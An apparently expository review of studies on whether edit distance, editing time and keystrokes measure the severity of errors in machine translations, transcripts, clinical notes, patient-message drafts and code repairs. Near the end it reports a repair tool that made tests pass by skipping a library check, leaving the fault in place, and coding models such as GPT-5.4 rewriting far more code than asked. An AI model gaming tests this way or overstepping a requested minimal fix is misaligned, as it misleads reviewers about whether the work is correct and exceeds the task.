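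TER's low figures probably have more to do with units than with copying. TER is a rate, whereas the experiment measured the total time for each answer, and a long answer takes longer to correct than a short one with the same share of errors. The translation data support this explanation. When Devatine and Abraham compared TER with the total time per sentence, they got correlations of 0.26 to 0.38. Scarton and colleagues had compared the same translators' HTER with time per word and got 0.58 to 0.71. The two groups used different types of correlation, which may account for part of the difference. Length may also explain some of the success of Levenshtein and compression distance, since both are totals that grow with the text.

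On the translation data, the compression distance no longer had an advantage over Levenshtein distance. For both, correlations with time ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Devatine and Abraham point out that the translators' editing tool did not directly support moving or copying blocks. The translators also had no ready-made answer to paste from, and a single sentence leaves little to rearrange. They typed most of their changes, and for typed changes the two distances are nearly proportional.

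A simple prediction test gave the same pattern. The researchers predicted the time for each edit by averaging the times of the five edits with the most similar distance. For the accounting answers, this explained 63% of the variation in time with the compression distance and 33% with Levenshtein. For the translations, with all five translators pooled, it explained 22% with the compression distance and 29% with Levenshtein. A distance that works well in one editing environment may therefore do poorly in another. If a company switches to a tool with better copying and pasting, its distances could rise while the work gets easier.

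### Reading, searching and deciding

Even an editor who types every change spends time on work that doesn't show in the text. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) tried to predict correction time from the changes alone. They ran 5,789 English sentences from two standard grammar-correction test sets through two automatic correction tools. With the originals, this made 17,367 sentences, which eight professional editors at the text-editing company Scribendi corrected with as few changes as possible. The three versions of a sentence went to different editors, so that nobody worked faster from having already seen it. The editors spent an average of 31 seconds on an original sentence and about 27 on one that a tool had already corrected.

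After removing corrections that took more than 250 seconds and merging duplicates, the researchers had 14,112 timed corrections. They trained their models on 80% of these and tested them on the rest. The best model used the number and types of edits, the number of edited words and the sentence lengths. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. The predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, a large error for a task that takes about half a minute.

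The number of edited words alone had a correlation of 0.52 with time, so knowing whether an edit concerned spelling, a preposition or a verb tense added little. Neural language models trained on the sentences themselves did no better than the simple statistical models. None of the models had information about which editor did the work, which probably accounts for some of the unexplained two thirds of the variation in time.

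Vadehra and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting takes up a significant part of the time. Their evidence is indirect. In the model, an unchanged sentence took less time than its length and lack of edits would otherwise predict, so the first edit adds more time than the second. Editors could be spending that extra time deciding, but they could also be placing the cursor and rereading the finished sentence. A direct test would time the decision separately from the correction.

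Of the kinds of edit in the model, paraphrasing has the most influence on time, followed by punctuation. The researchers scaled each kind of edit by how much its frequency varies between sentences, so a common, quick edit can have more influence than a rare, slow one. Punctuation's high rank therefore doesn't mean that a comma takes longer to fix than a misspelling.

Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012), in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, studied short edits that took a long time. Eight editors, six of them professional translators, corrected English-Spanish machine translations of news. For each editor, the researchers picked four sentences with few changes but a long editing time per word. They compared these with four sentences of similar length and HTER that the same editor had finished quickly. This gave 32 slow sentences and 32 quick ones.

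Most kinds of error occurred in both groups, but in different proportions. Wrong endings on otherwise correct words made up 18% of the errors in the quick sentences and 10% in the slow ones. Words of the wrong part of speech, such as a noun in place of a verb, made up 5% in the quick sentences and 9% in the slow ones. The slow sentences also had more untranslated words, more mistranslated idioms and more phrases in the wrong place.

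Some of the slow cases were names that the machine had translated as ordinary words. It turned the German town of Bad Homburg into "mala Homburg", using the Spanish word for "bad", and a man called Stanley Brand into "Marca de Stanley", the brand of Stanley. Fixing these names takes a few keystrokes, but the editor first has to work out that the phrase is a name, perhaps by going back to the English or looking it up.

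These results are weak evidence that time reflects severity somewhat better than distance does. A wrong word ending rarely misleads a reader, but an idiom translated literally or a garbled name can. However, Koponen and colleagues classified the errors by how hard they should be to fix, not by how much harm they would do, and studied only 64 sentences.

Reading also takes effort, and longer sentences take more of it. Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, used ratings rather than time. Three professional translators had rated how much editing each machine translation would need, and Koponen looked for sentences where their ratings disagreed with the edits that someone later made. In 37 sentences, the raters expected at least half of the text to need editing, but the edit rate was 33% or less. These sentences averaged 40 words,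 counting punctuation marks, while a comparison group with similar edit rates and good ratings averaged 19. The poorly rated sentences also had more words in the wrong place (24% compared with 15%).

Koponen noticed that long sentences often had one passage full of errors and another that the editor hardly touched. The bad passage seems to have lowered the raters' opinion of the whole sentence. In the opposite case, where raters expected little work but the edit rate was 45% or more, editors had often changed only word endings. The ratings measure expected rather than actual effort, but they fit the timing results. In both, reordering seems hard for its edit count and changing endings seems easy.

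### Distance from an independent version

The grammar experiment also tested estimates of correction time based on an independent reference instead of a real correction. Vadehra and colleagues used their model to estimate how long an editor would need to turn each tool's output into a standard reference, then compared the resulting rankings with people's judgments of quality. The estimate worked well for two rankings, giving lower times for better tools, but not for others.

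In one comparison of 15 sets of corrections, people rated a set by human editors highest and one by the language model GPT-3.5 second. But these two sets had the longest estimated correction times. Both rewrote the sentences more freely than the others, with two to three times as many edits, so they ended up further from the reference. In a comparison of 12 older tools, the learners' original, uncorrected sentences had the shortest estimated time.

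Neither result reflects real editing work, since nobody corrected these outputs. An editor might have accepted many of GPT-3.5's sentences unchanged. When fluent text differs from the expected wording, scoring it by distance to an independent reference can rank the best output near the bottom, and a tool can improve its score by making no edits.

### Drafts that take longer to correct than to replace

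When a draft is very poor, an editor may do better to start again. Speech researchers measure a draft's quality by its word error rate, the word-level edit distance to a correct transcript divided by the length of that transcript. In *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016), people recruited online transcribed recorded talks, either from scratch or by correcting automatic drafts of varying quality. Correcting a draft was faster only if its word error rate was below about 30%. With a worse draft, having to listen, read, compare and find each mistake takes longer than typing from scratch, which mostly involves just listening and typing.

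A draft with two thirds of its words right can still be worse than no draft. Edit distance doesn't capture this, because it counts every correct word equally, however hard that word is to find among the wrong ones. According to the same paper, transcribers may not realise it either, and may keep repairing a draft they should have thrown away. Their correction time then reflects a poor choice of method as well as a poor draft.

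In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues used better drafts and checked the finished transcripts against correct ones. Nine people, from skilled transcribers to crowd workers, transcribed short stretches of four English talks that were difficult for the speech recogniser. For every participant, correcting the draft was about twice as fast as typing from scratch. The drafts' word error rate averaged 17.6%, so the result is consistent with a threshold of 30%.

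After correction, the average word error rate was still 13.1%, so the transcribers had lowered the drafts' error rate by only about a quarter. Those who typed from scratch, without seeing the draft, had an error rate of 21.2%, which was higher than the machine's own, largely because of poor results from the crowd workers. In general, drafts with more errors still had more errors after correction.

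Sperber and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which the transcriber saw the draft but had to retype every word into an empty box. This took about as long as typing from scratch. It left slightly more errors on average (14.4%) than ordinary correction, but fewer in the worst drafts, those with a word error rate of about 29% or more, presumably because having to type each word made people check it. Ordinary correction was fastest at every error rate, but it saved some of that time on bad drafts because transcribers overlooked errors.

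Neither the distance nor the correction time reflects errors that people miss, so if they miss more in worse drafts, both measures will understate the gap between bad drafts and good ones. Only the independent transcripts revealed the problem here. Koponen found a similar problem in translation, where a few corrected sentences lacked words or whole clauses from the original.

Live captioning leaves even less room for checking, because the speaker sets the pace. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a 75-person study of people without professional training correcting automatic captions together in real time. Their corrections could make the captions accurate enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing users to rate them as understandable. Correcting live captions takes about as long as the talk, whatever the quality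 of the draft, so counting the remaining errors is more useful than measuring the time spent.

### Differences between editors

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between editors. The five translators in Scarton and colleagues' experiment averaged between 2.4 and 4.2 seconds per word on identical drafts. The fastest made slightly more edits (an average HTER of 0.27) than one who took one and a half times as long (0.25).

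The researchers compared each translator's time with the average time of the other four and found a rank correlation between 0.58 and 0.63. A score based on the output alone uses no information about the individual translator, so it can't be expected to predict that person's time much better than the other four translators' actual times do.

A rough calculation gives the limit. Assume that the times of any two translators have the same correlation, *r*, and treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones. The correlation between one translator's time and the average of four others is then

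2*r* / √(1 + 3*r*).

Setting this to 0.61, the average of the five results, gives *r* ≈ 0.48. Averaging over more translators would raise the correlation towards √*r*, or about 0.69, which is the highest correlation any score for the draft could have with a single translator's time. A measure taken from the translator's own correction can exceed this limit, as keystrokes did for two of the five, because it also reflects how that person works.

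The same test helps explain why keystrokes did better than HTER. One translator's keystrokes predicted the average time of the other four at 0.54 to 0.60, and one translator's HTER predicted it at 0.45 to 0.62. Judged adequacy, which needs no editing, reached 0.51 to 0.61. Keystrokes were clearly better only at predicting the time of the person who typed them, so the additional information in the log seems to be mostly about the editor.

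Koponen and colleagues examined these personal differences. Their eight editors all corrected the same 20 sentences, with the same instructions to change as little as possible. Pairs of editors were generally more alike in how much they changed than in how long they took. Two editors were consistently fast. Another was the third slowest but made the second-smallest edits and used fewer keystrokes than either fast editor.

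The logs suggest several reasons. Some editors reused the machine's words and moved them with cut and paste, while others typed a new passage and then deleted the old one, including words that were the same in both. Some seemed to plan a change and make it once, and others changed a passage several times before they were satisfied. One editor's very high keystroke count may come from moving around the sentence with the arrow keys. These habits affect the keystroke log but don't change how good the machine's output was.

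The gap between distance and time therefore comes partly from reading, searching and deciding, which depend in part on the output and can be evidence of how bad it is, and partly from the editor's working habits, which are noise when judging the output. A single log mixes the two, but the effects of habit should largely average out if several people correct each system's output.

Koponen and colleagues' data allow a small test of this idea. The drafts came from eight translation systems that human judges had already ranked in a public evaluation, and each editor corrected a similar number of sentences from each system. Ranking the systems by average editing time gave nearly the same order as the judges' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.83 for time per word, 0.74 for HTER and 0.67 for keystrokes. Time, a process-based measure, therefore matched the judges' ranking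 better than the distance did, but keystrokes, which are also process-based, matched it less well. With only eight systems, a few changes in rank would alter these figures considerably. The judges also chose the translations they thought better, without grading the harm that the errors might do.

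## Tests against errors of known severity

To test whether a measure reflects severity, researchers must judge each error independently of how much an editor changed or how long the change took. Some have graded the errors in a draft themselves. Others have asked separate raters how much of the meaning survived, or have planted serious errors and counted how many the editors fixed. In these tests, distance and editing time both rise with the number of errors that people notice. Neither reliably shows how serious a particular error is, and people often miss the serious ones.

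### Which errors raise the distance and which raise the time

For the eye-tracking experiment in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, two researchers graded every error in the Dutch drafts that Google Translate had produced from eight English newspaper passages in January 2014. They first read only the Dutch and marked problems of grammar, spelling, style and logic, then compared it with the English and marked changes of meaning. Each type of error had a weight from 0, for a change that isn't really an error, to 4, for contradictions and other problems that severely damage comprehension. Only errors that both researchers accepted stayed in the analysis.

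The 13 professionals and 10 students corrected the passages to a publishable standard, producing 721 edited sentences. In both groups, sentences with more error weight per word had a higher HTER and took longer to correct. Editors also looked at these sentences more often and typed in more separate bursts. Of the seven measures, only the average length of a gaze and the pause ratio did not vary with error weight. The pause ratio varied with experience, with students spending more of their time pausing than professionals.

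When the researchers separated the errors by type, distance and time did not always rise with the same types. HTER rose with spelling errors and with errors of agreement, such as an adjective whose ending doesn't fit its noun, but neither type predicted any of the process-based measures. Editing time depended most on coherence errors, where a passage doesn't make sense or lacks a logical link. Some changes of meaning raised HTER and also made the editors look for longer. In one, the machine translated "donned shades", meaning "put on sunglasses", as "vormden schaduwen", or "created shadows".

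An incoherent passage is more likely to mislead a reader than a wrong adjective ending, so the result slightly favours time as a guide to severity, as did the slow and quick edits in the study by Koponen and colleagues. But the weights reflect how hard the text is to understand, not the harm it could do. The annotators had a category for contradictions of the source, such as "Do buy this product", but the drafts contained none, so the experiment could not show how either measure responds to them.

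The 721 corrections are also repeated corrections of the same 63 sentences, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. The researchers merged rare types of error until each had at least ten instances, so the estimate for a type may be based on about ten sentences. They tested more than a dozen types against seven measures, so some links could be due to chance. The effect of spelling on HTER, for example, was significant only for the students.

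Another limit is the translation system, which Google had replaced with a neural one by the time the article appeared. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment. Newer drafts have a different mix of errors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had annotators mark errors in a sample of neural translations into Italian and Dutch. Of the 284 errors, 102 were mistranslations and only 10 were spelling errors. The surface errors that made HTER diverge from editing time in 2014 may therefore matter less now.

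### Ranking by distance and ranking by meaning

Evaluators often use HTER as a substitute for a human judgment of quality. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues tested whether it is a good one in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016). Crowd workers rated on a 100-point scale how adequately a machine translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation. The researchers hid deliberately damaged translations among the tasks and dropped workers who didn't reliably rate them lower. Each translation received at least 15 ratings, which reduced the effect of individual disagreement. Volunteers separately corrected the same translations with as few changes as possible.

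Across nine language pairs, the correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from 0.54 for English-German to 0.78 for German-English, so HTER accounted for about 30% to 60% of the variation in rated meaning. As with editing time, TER against an independent reference correlated much more weakly, from 0.04 to 0.51.

Graham and colleagues point out that the first test of HTER, by Snover's team, compared just two systems, one known to be strong and one known to be weak. A wide gap in quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

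Graham and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice, using a 2013 contest for programs that predict how good a translation is without seeing a reference. The organisers had scored 17 programs on English-Spanish translations by comparing their predictions with HTER. Graham and colleagues compared the same predictions with new ratings of meaning. The ratings correlated with HTER at 0.68 on these translations, but using them instead of HTER changed the order of the leading programs.

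| Program | Rank against rated meaning | Rank against HTER |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-ISL-noB | 1 | 5 |
| DCU-SYMC-rc | 2 | 1 |
| CNGL-SVRPLS | 3 | 4 |
| CNGL-SVR | 4 | 6 |
| CMU-ISL-full | 5 | 7 |
| DCU-SYMC-ra | 6 | 3 |
| SHEFMIN-FS | 7 | 2 |

Graham and colleagues' rankings suggest that HTER could separate the good programs from the bad ones but was no help in picking the best. This is narrower than their own conclusion that HTER is not a sufficient substitute for human assessment. The same seven programs lead under both measures, and the two rankings of all 17 programs have a rank correlation of about 0.91. Within the top seven, though, the rank correlation is −0.07, so the two orders are practically unrelated.

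Defenders of HTER can reply that meaning and editing effort are different targets. Denkowski and Lavie argued in 2012 that a method suited to judging a finished translation may not suit judging a draft for an editor. A translation agency planning its editors' work needs to know how much editing a draft will take, and Scarton and colleagues found that HTER tracked editing time better than ratings of adequacy did. This is a good defence of HTER as a measure of effort, but not as a measure of severity, because a draft can need little editing and still convey the wrong meaning.

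The ratings don't measure severity either, since the raters were not asked what would happen to someone who relied on the text. They are also sometimes wrong. Graham and colleagues looked at translations that raters had marked low but an editor had left unchanged, so HTER was zero. One, a Spanish version of "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought", scored 43 out of 100. It was ungrammatical, and the editor should have corrected it. Another had the same score but was a fair translation. The machine had translated "A straightforward man" as "a simple man" in Spanish, and the raters were comparing it with a reference that said "a sincere man". A distance of zero can therefore mean that the sentence was sound or that the editor missed an error, and it takes another check to find out which.

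### Clinical notes

Mistakes in medical records have more obvious consequences than mistakes in news translations. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) measured editing time, edit distance and error counts for the same set of notes. They used recordings of 57 mock consultations, each about ten minutes long. Language models wrote the part of each note covering the patient's history.

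Five general practitioners listened to every recording and corrected five notes for each, four written by the models and one by the doctor who held the consultation. This produced 1,425 corrected notes. The practitioners didn't know that any of the notes came from a doctor. After correcting a note, they listed its incorrect statements and omissions, and marked an error as critical if it could lead to legal liability. The researchers averaged the five practitioners' results and computed rank correlations with the number of errors.

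| Measure | Incorrect statements | Omissions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.76 |

Time did at least as well as distance in every column, but the comparison puts distance at a slight disadvantage. The ranges come from two ways of combining distances to three texts: the corrected note, the consulting doctor's note and the practitioner's own jottings. Distance to the corrected note alone had a rank correlation of 0.78 with editing time, higher than any other automatic measure in the study, including BERTScore (0.69), which uses a language model to compare texts.

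Distance and time agree here because both reflect how much text the practitioner had to change. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that omissions affect time more strongly because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a false one. If so, omissions add more to the time whether or not they are more dangerous. The correlations can't show whether they are, because critical and trivial errors are counted equally.

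*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at a Californian health system in 2024, in which 31 physicians used a program that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The physicians assessed 356 drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 1 to the inclusion of an irrelevant detail, that a patient could use a computer. They gave a 4 to a wrongly added instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and a 5 to a draft that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

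Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common type of error, but only 7 of 64 (11%) were rated that high, compared with 14 of the 74 false statements (19%), which the program had either invented or misattributed from the visit. The numbers are small, but together with Moramarco's result they suggest that omissions may take longer to fix than false statements but be dangerous less often.

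The software vendor separately reported the percentage of words the physicians had changed, with data on individual notes for 960 visits. The median was 9.0%, and physicians had left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors, who did report errors, changed a median of 8.3%. A physician who prefers a particular style of note can evidently produce a large distance without finding any errors. But there were only three of these specialists, and Taylor and colleagues did not match severity and editing note by note.

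A doctor can also correct something that isn't an error. Moramarco's practitioners found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the notes written by the consulting doctors. They spent 96.5 seconds on each of these notes, compared with 136.4 seconds on a machine-written one. A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes and found nothing wrong with one of them. Its "incorrect statements" were conclusions that the doctor had reasonably drawn but the patient had never stated.

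The practitioners also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, while the usual minimum for drawing conclusions is 0.667. Some recorded every detail, and others only the most important facts. Averaging across the five reduces this noise, but it can't recover an error that all five missed, because the error count, the distance and the time all come from the same people.

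### Planted errors in translations

Planting errors solves this problem, because the researchers know where each error is even if nobody corrects it. Sarti's team put 13 errors that they considered critical into machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. In one abstract they deleted the Dutch word "geen" (no), which turned a finding of no significant differences into one of significant differences. They also swapped numbers, altered acronyms, and replaced the name of one enzyme with another. In a post about the video game *The Last of Us*, they translated the title literally.

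The study involved 42 professional translators. Of these, 24 corrected the texts with the planted errors, half working on Italian translations and half on Dutch, while the others made preliminary corrections or judged the results. Six of the 24 saw plain text, and the other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong. For six of them, the highlights marked words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. For another six, the highlights came from a trained error detector, and for the last six, from the translation model's own uncertainty.

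Without highlights, the translators corrected 44% of the planted errors. With highlights they corrected between 60% and 63%. The rates differed widely from error to error, as some of the results show when converted to numbers of translators:

| Planted error | Corrected without highlights (of 6) | Corrected with highlights (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Game title translated literally | 5 | 18 |
| Wrong number | 4 | 15 |
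| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong scientific term | 4 | 13 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 | 9 |
| Negation removed from a medical finding | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong acronym, in one of the abstracts | 0 | 6 |

Almost all the translators restored the game title, but 14 of the 24 left the medical finding reversed. The wrong title looks odd to anyone who knows the game, whereas the false finding reads like any other sentence in an abstract. The error detector and the uncertainty method highlighted the missing negation in both languages, but only 5 of the 12 translators who saw those highlights restored it.

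Sarti and colleagues don't report separate edit counts or times for the planted errors, so we don't know how much work each repair took. For the texts as a whole, the amount of editing was a poor measure of what was wrong with a draft. Within each language, translators edited the same drafts, with equally severe errors, but the amount they changed differed depending on whether they saw highlights. Italian translators changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them.

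More editing didn't reliably leave fewer serious errors either. Other translators checked a sample of the Italian results and found an average of 19 major errors in the versions edited without highlights and 28 in those edited with the error detector's highlights. The editors who saw highlights had changed about three times as much text. Each group had only three translators, so the difference in errors may come from the individuals.

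Highlights had no consistent effect on speed. Two thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without on the medical abstracts, some taking up to twice as long. The same proportion were faster with them on the social media posts, some up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in the abstracts led translators to check terminology, while those in the posts marked style issues that were quick to fix.

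They also built a statistical model of how long each passage took to edit, based on the length of the draft, the language, the type of text, the highlights, and the identities of the translator and the passage. The model explained 93% of the variation in editing time, compared with 41% without the terms for translator and passage identity.

Dropping the translator's identity and the passage's identity together removes two kinds of information, so the fall doesn't mean that half of the variation comes from differences between editors. The translator's identity covers everything constant about that person, such as typing speed and thoroughness. The passage's identity covers everything constant about the passage, including a difficult source text, obscure terms and the errors in the draft. The two percentages don't show how much each identity contributed. Severity could account for some of what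 the passage terms explain, but so could a rare word that every editor has to look up. To separate the effect of severity from the others, researchers would need to give different editors versions of the same passage that differ only in how serious the error is.

Sarti and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the translation improved. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors.

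### Planted errors in messages to patients

Doctors in the United States increasingly answer patients' online messages by editing replies drafted by a language model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* names edit distance and message length as common measures of how clinicians change these drafts. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether the editing removes dangerous errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics took part in a simulation in which they reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors.

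Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so the distance for those messages was zero. Since at least 65% missed each error and at most 45% left the draft untouched, at least 20% edited the message but still sent it with the error. The distance for their messages was above zero, but it reflected a change of tone or some lesser point, and the danger to the patient remained.

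Nine out of ten physicians trusted the drafts, and three quarters believed they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That would be a problem for any correction-based measure, because the better a system is on average, the less its rare errors would show up in the corrections. The experiment was small and had no real patients. Physicians might be more careful when someone's health is at stake, or less careful at the end of a long day.

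### What a missed error adds to each measure

An overlooked error adds nothing to the distance and at most some reading time to the work of correction. If a share *p* of editors correct a planted translation error, and the correction takes *d* word edits, the error adds *p* × *d* to the edit count, averaged over all the editors.

The game title was translated literally into Italian as "L'ultimo di noi". Changing it back to "The Last of Us" takes four word edits (three substitutions and one insertion). Of the 24 translators, 23 made this correction, so the title error adds an average of 3.8 edits (4 × 23/24). Restoring the missing negation takes one edit, which 10 of the 24 made, so that error adds 0.42. The wrong title therefore counts about nine times as much as the reversed medical finding. A factor of four comes from the number of words edited, and the rest from the translators who missed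 the negation.

Averaging over several editors largely removes the effect of their working habits, but not the bias from missed errors, because each miss lowers the average. Editing time has the same bias, since only editors who notice an error spend time fixing it. A log has one small advantage over a distance, because if an editor passed a long sentence in two seconds, the log is evidence that the editor didn't read it properly. But an editor can read attentively and still miss an error in a plausible sentence.

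Adding editors helps, but less than one might hope. If three editors each had a 14 in 24 chance of missing the negation, independently of one another, all three would miss it about 20% of the time. Real editors probably aren't independent, because a fluent, believable error misleads most of them in the same way.

The share of errors that people miss also varies from task to task. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong on the page, but the same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* notes that changes of intent or emphasis may not be apparent from the text either.

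Planted errors can be used to estimate how many errors an editor misses. Suppose an editor fixes 44% of the planted errors and ten serious errors made by the machine. If the editor is equally good at finding both kinds, the machine made about 10/0.44, or 23, serious errors, and 13 remain. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the planted errors were literal game titles, the same editor would appear to miss almost nothing.

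## Expert review of code that needed repair

When an editor overlooks a missing "not", neither the edited text nor the log shows the error. People can check code, however, by running it. Programmers write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test gives a pass or a fail, which doesn't measure how much of the code is wrong or how long it would take to fix.

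HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, includes one that asks whether a whole number *n* is the sum of four positive even numbers. The smallest such sum is 8, so *n* must be even and at least 8. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, show two wrong answers by language models, each a single character away from the right one. The table adds an invented answer that is correct but has its two conditions in the other order. It counts tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. (`n % 2 == 0` means that dividing *n* by 2 leaves no remainder.)

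| Condition in the function | Token edits to match the reference | Wrong results for the 50 even numbers from 2 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| `n >= 8 and n % 2 == 0` (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| `n >= 4 and n % 2 == 0` | 1 | 2 |
| `n <= 8 and n % 2 == 0` | 1 | 49 |
| `n % 2 == 0 and n >= 8` | 8 | 0 |

The two faulty versions are the same distance from the reference, although one fails for 4 and 6 and the other for every even number except 8. The version furthest from the reference is correct. Tests can distinguish these cases, but only with suitable inputs. All four versions would pass if tested on just 8 and a few odd numbers.

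A one-character slip can also open a security hole. In C, a loop that copies data into a fixed-size space may need `<` in its condition. With `<=` it writes one item past the end, and an attacker may use that to crash or take over the program. Serious memory-safety flaws like this can have short fixes. *MemRepair* (2026), which tests an automatic repair system, reports that human fixes for one set of memory-safety flaws averaged about 10 lines. Human fixes for a set of issues in large C++ projects averaged about 70.

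### Token edits, tree edits and patch size

Token edit distance is the Levenshtein distance calculated over tokens instead of characters, so changing the name `n` to `number` counts as one edit, not five. Tree edit distance compares the structure of two programs. Before a computer runs code, it converts the text into a tree in which each operation sits above the things it applies to. An edit can relabel a node, delete a node (its branches move up to the node above) or insert one.

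Suppose a model computes an invoice as `price - discount * quantity`. Multiplication comes first, so three items at £10 with £2 off each come to £4 instead of £24. The corrected version is `(price - discount) * quantity`, which is two token edits away, one for each parenthesis. The trees contain no parentheses, only the order of the operations, so −(price, ×(discount, quantity)) has to become ×(−(price, discount), quantity):

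1. Delete the ×. Its branches move up, which gives −(price, discount, quantity).
2. Change the − to ×, which gives ×(price, discount, quantity).
3. Insert a new − above price and discount.

No shorter sequence works, so the tree distance is 3. If the programmer adds a second, redundant pair of parentheses, the token distance rises from 2 to 4, but the tree distance stays at 3. Differences in notation that have no effect therefore don't change the tree distance.

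Patch size is the coarsest of the three. A patch is the set of changes that turns one version of the code into another. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) measures patch size by the number of lines added plus the number removed, and by the number of files affected. Changing a line counts as removing the old one and adding a new one, so a one-character fix adds up to two lines. The paper counts new files separately because coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands on their own) sometimes leave behind scripts they made for their own use.

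### The nearest correct program

Measuring any of these distances requires a corrected program. Tools for automated program repair search for one by generating candidate changes, running the tests on each, and keeping those that pass. Software for marking student exercises can search a collection of correct programs for the one nearest to the student's attempt, then use the distance between them to measure how far the student was from a solution. HTER uses the same idea, but relies on a fluent speaker instead of tests to decide what is acceptable.

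Adding more correct programs to the collection can shrink the distance even though the student's work hasn't changed. A large distance may just mean that the student took an approach the collection doesn't include.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues used Levenshtein distance to estimate the repair effort for 557 incorrect solutions by six models. In 17 cases the model had taken a different approach from the reference, so one of the researchers corrected the model's own solution and measured the distance to that version instead. Finding and classifying the errors in all 557 solutions took about 328 person-hours.

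Language models could supply the corrected program, but they may rewrite the original in the process. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) finds that models are better at writing a solution from scratch than at fixing one with minimal changes, especially when the human fix altered very few lines. A complete rewrite is a poor target in education, where the student's own structure matters, because the distance to it mostly reflects differences in style.

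Minimal changes carry the opposite risk. Because tests try only some of the possible inputs, a small patch can remove the symptom they check for and leave the fault in place. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic simplification switched off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The library checked whether each coordinate had an imaginary part, but without simplification the check was true for any number.

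The developers changed the check so that it explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is zero. A repair tool called CodeStory instead made the library skip the check whenever simplification is off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but with this patch the library accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. Not counting indentation, the wrong patch adds three tokens and the right one adds four.

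SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real issues from Python projects. It checks a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the developers' tests on passing patches from three repair tools, and 7.8% failed. Using tests generated to expose differences, they found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' version. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% to be definitely wrong. Many of the rest were hard to judge because the issue didn't specify the right behaviour. They estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were incorrect.

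### Repairs that change too much

Coding models also make correct repairs that are far larger than necessary. Here the model is the corrector, and the distance runs from the faulty code to the model's repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, call this over-editing. They took 400 working Python functions and planted one or two small faults in each, so they knew a small fix in advance. In half the functions it was a single token. They define

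excess = d(repair, faulty code) − d(original, faulty code),

where d is the number of token edits divided by the token count of the longer version.

For the exercise about even numbers, the faulty line `return n <= 8 and n % 2 == 0` has ten tokens, and changing `<=` to `>=` gives d = 1/10. Suppose a model also adds a check that *n* is a whole number: `return isinstance(n, int) and n >= 8 and n % 2 == 0`. This version has 17 tokens and is eight edits from the faulty line, so d = 8/17, or 0.47, and the excess is 0.37.

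The average excess across the models was 0.195. To fix a one-line fault in one function, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version and the one-line fix both passed all five tests. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

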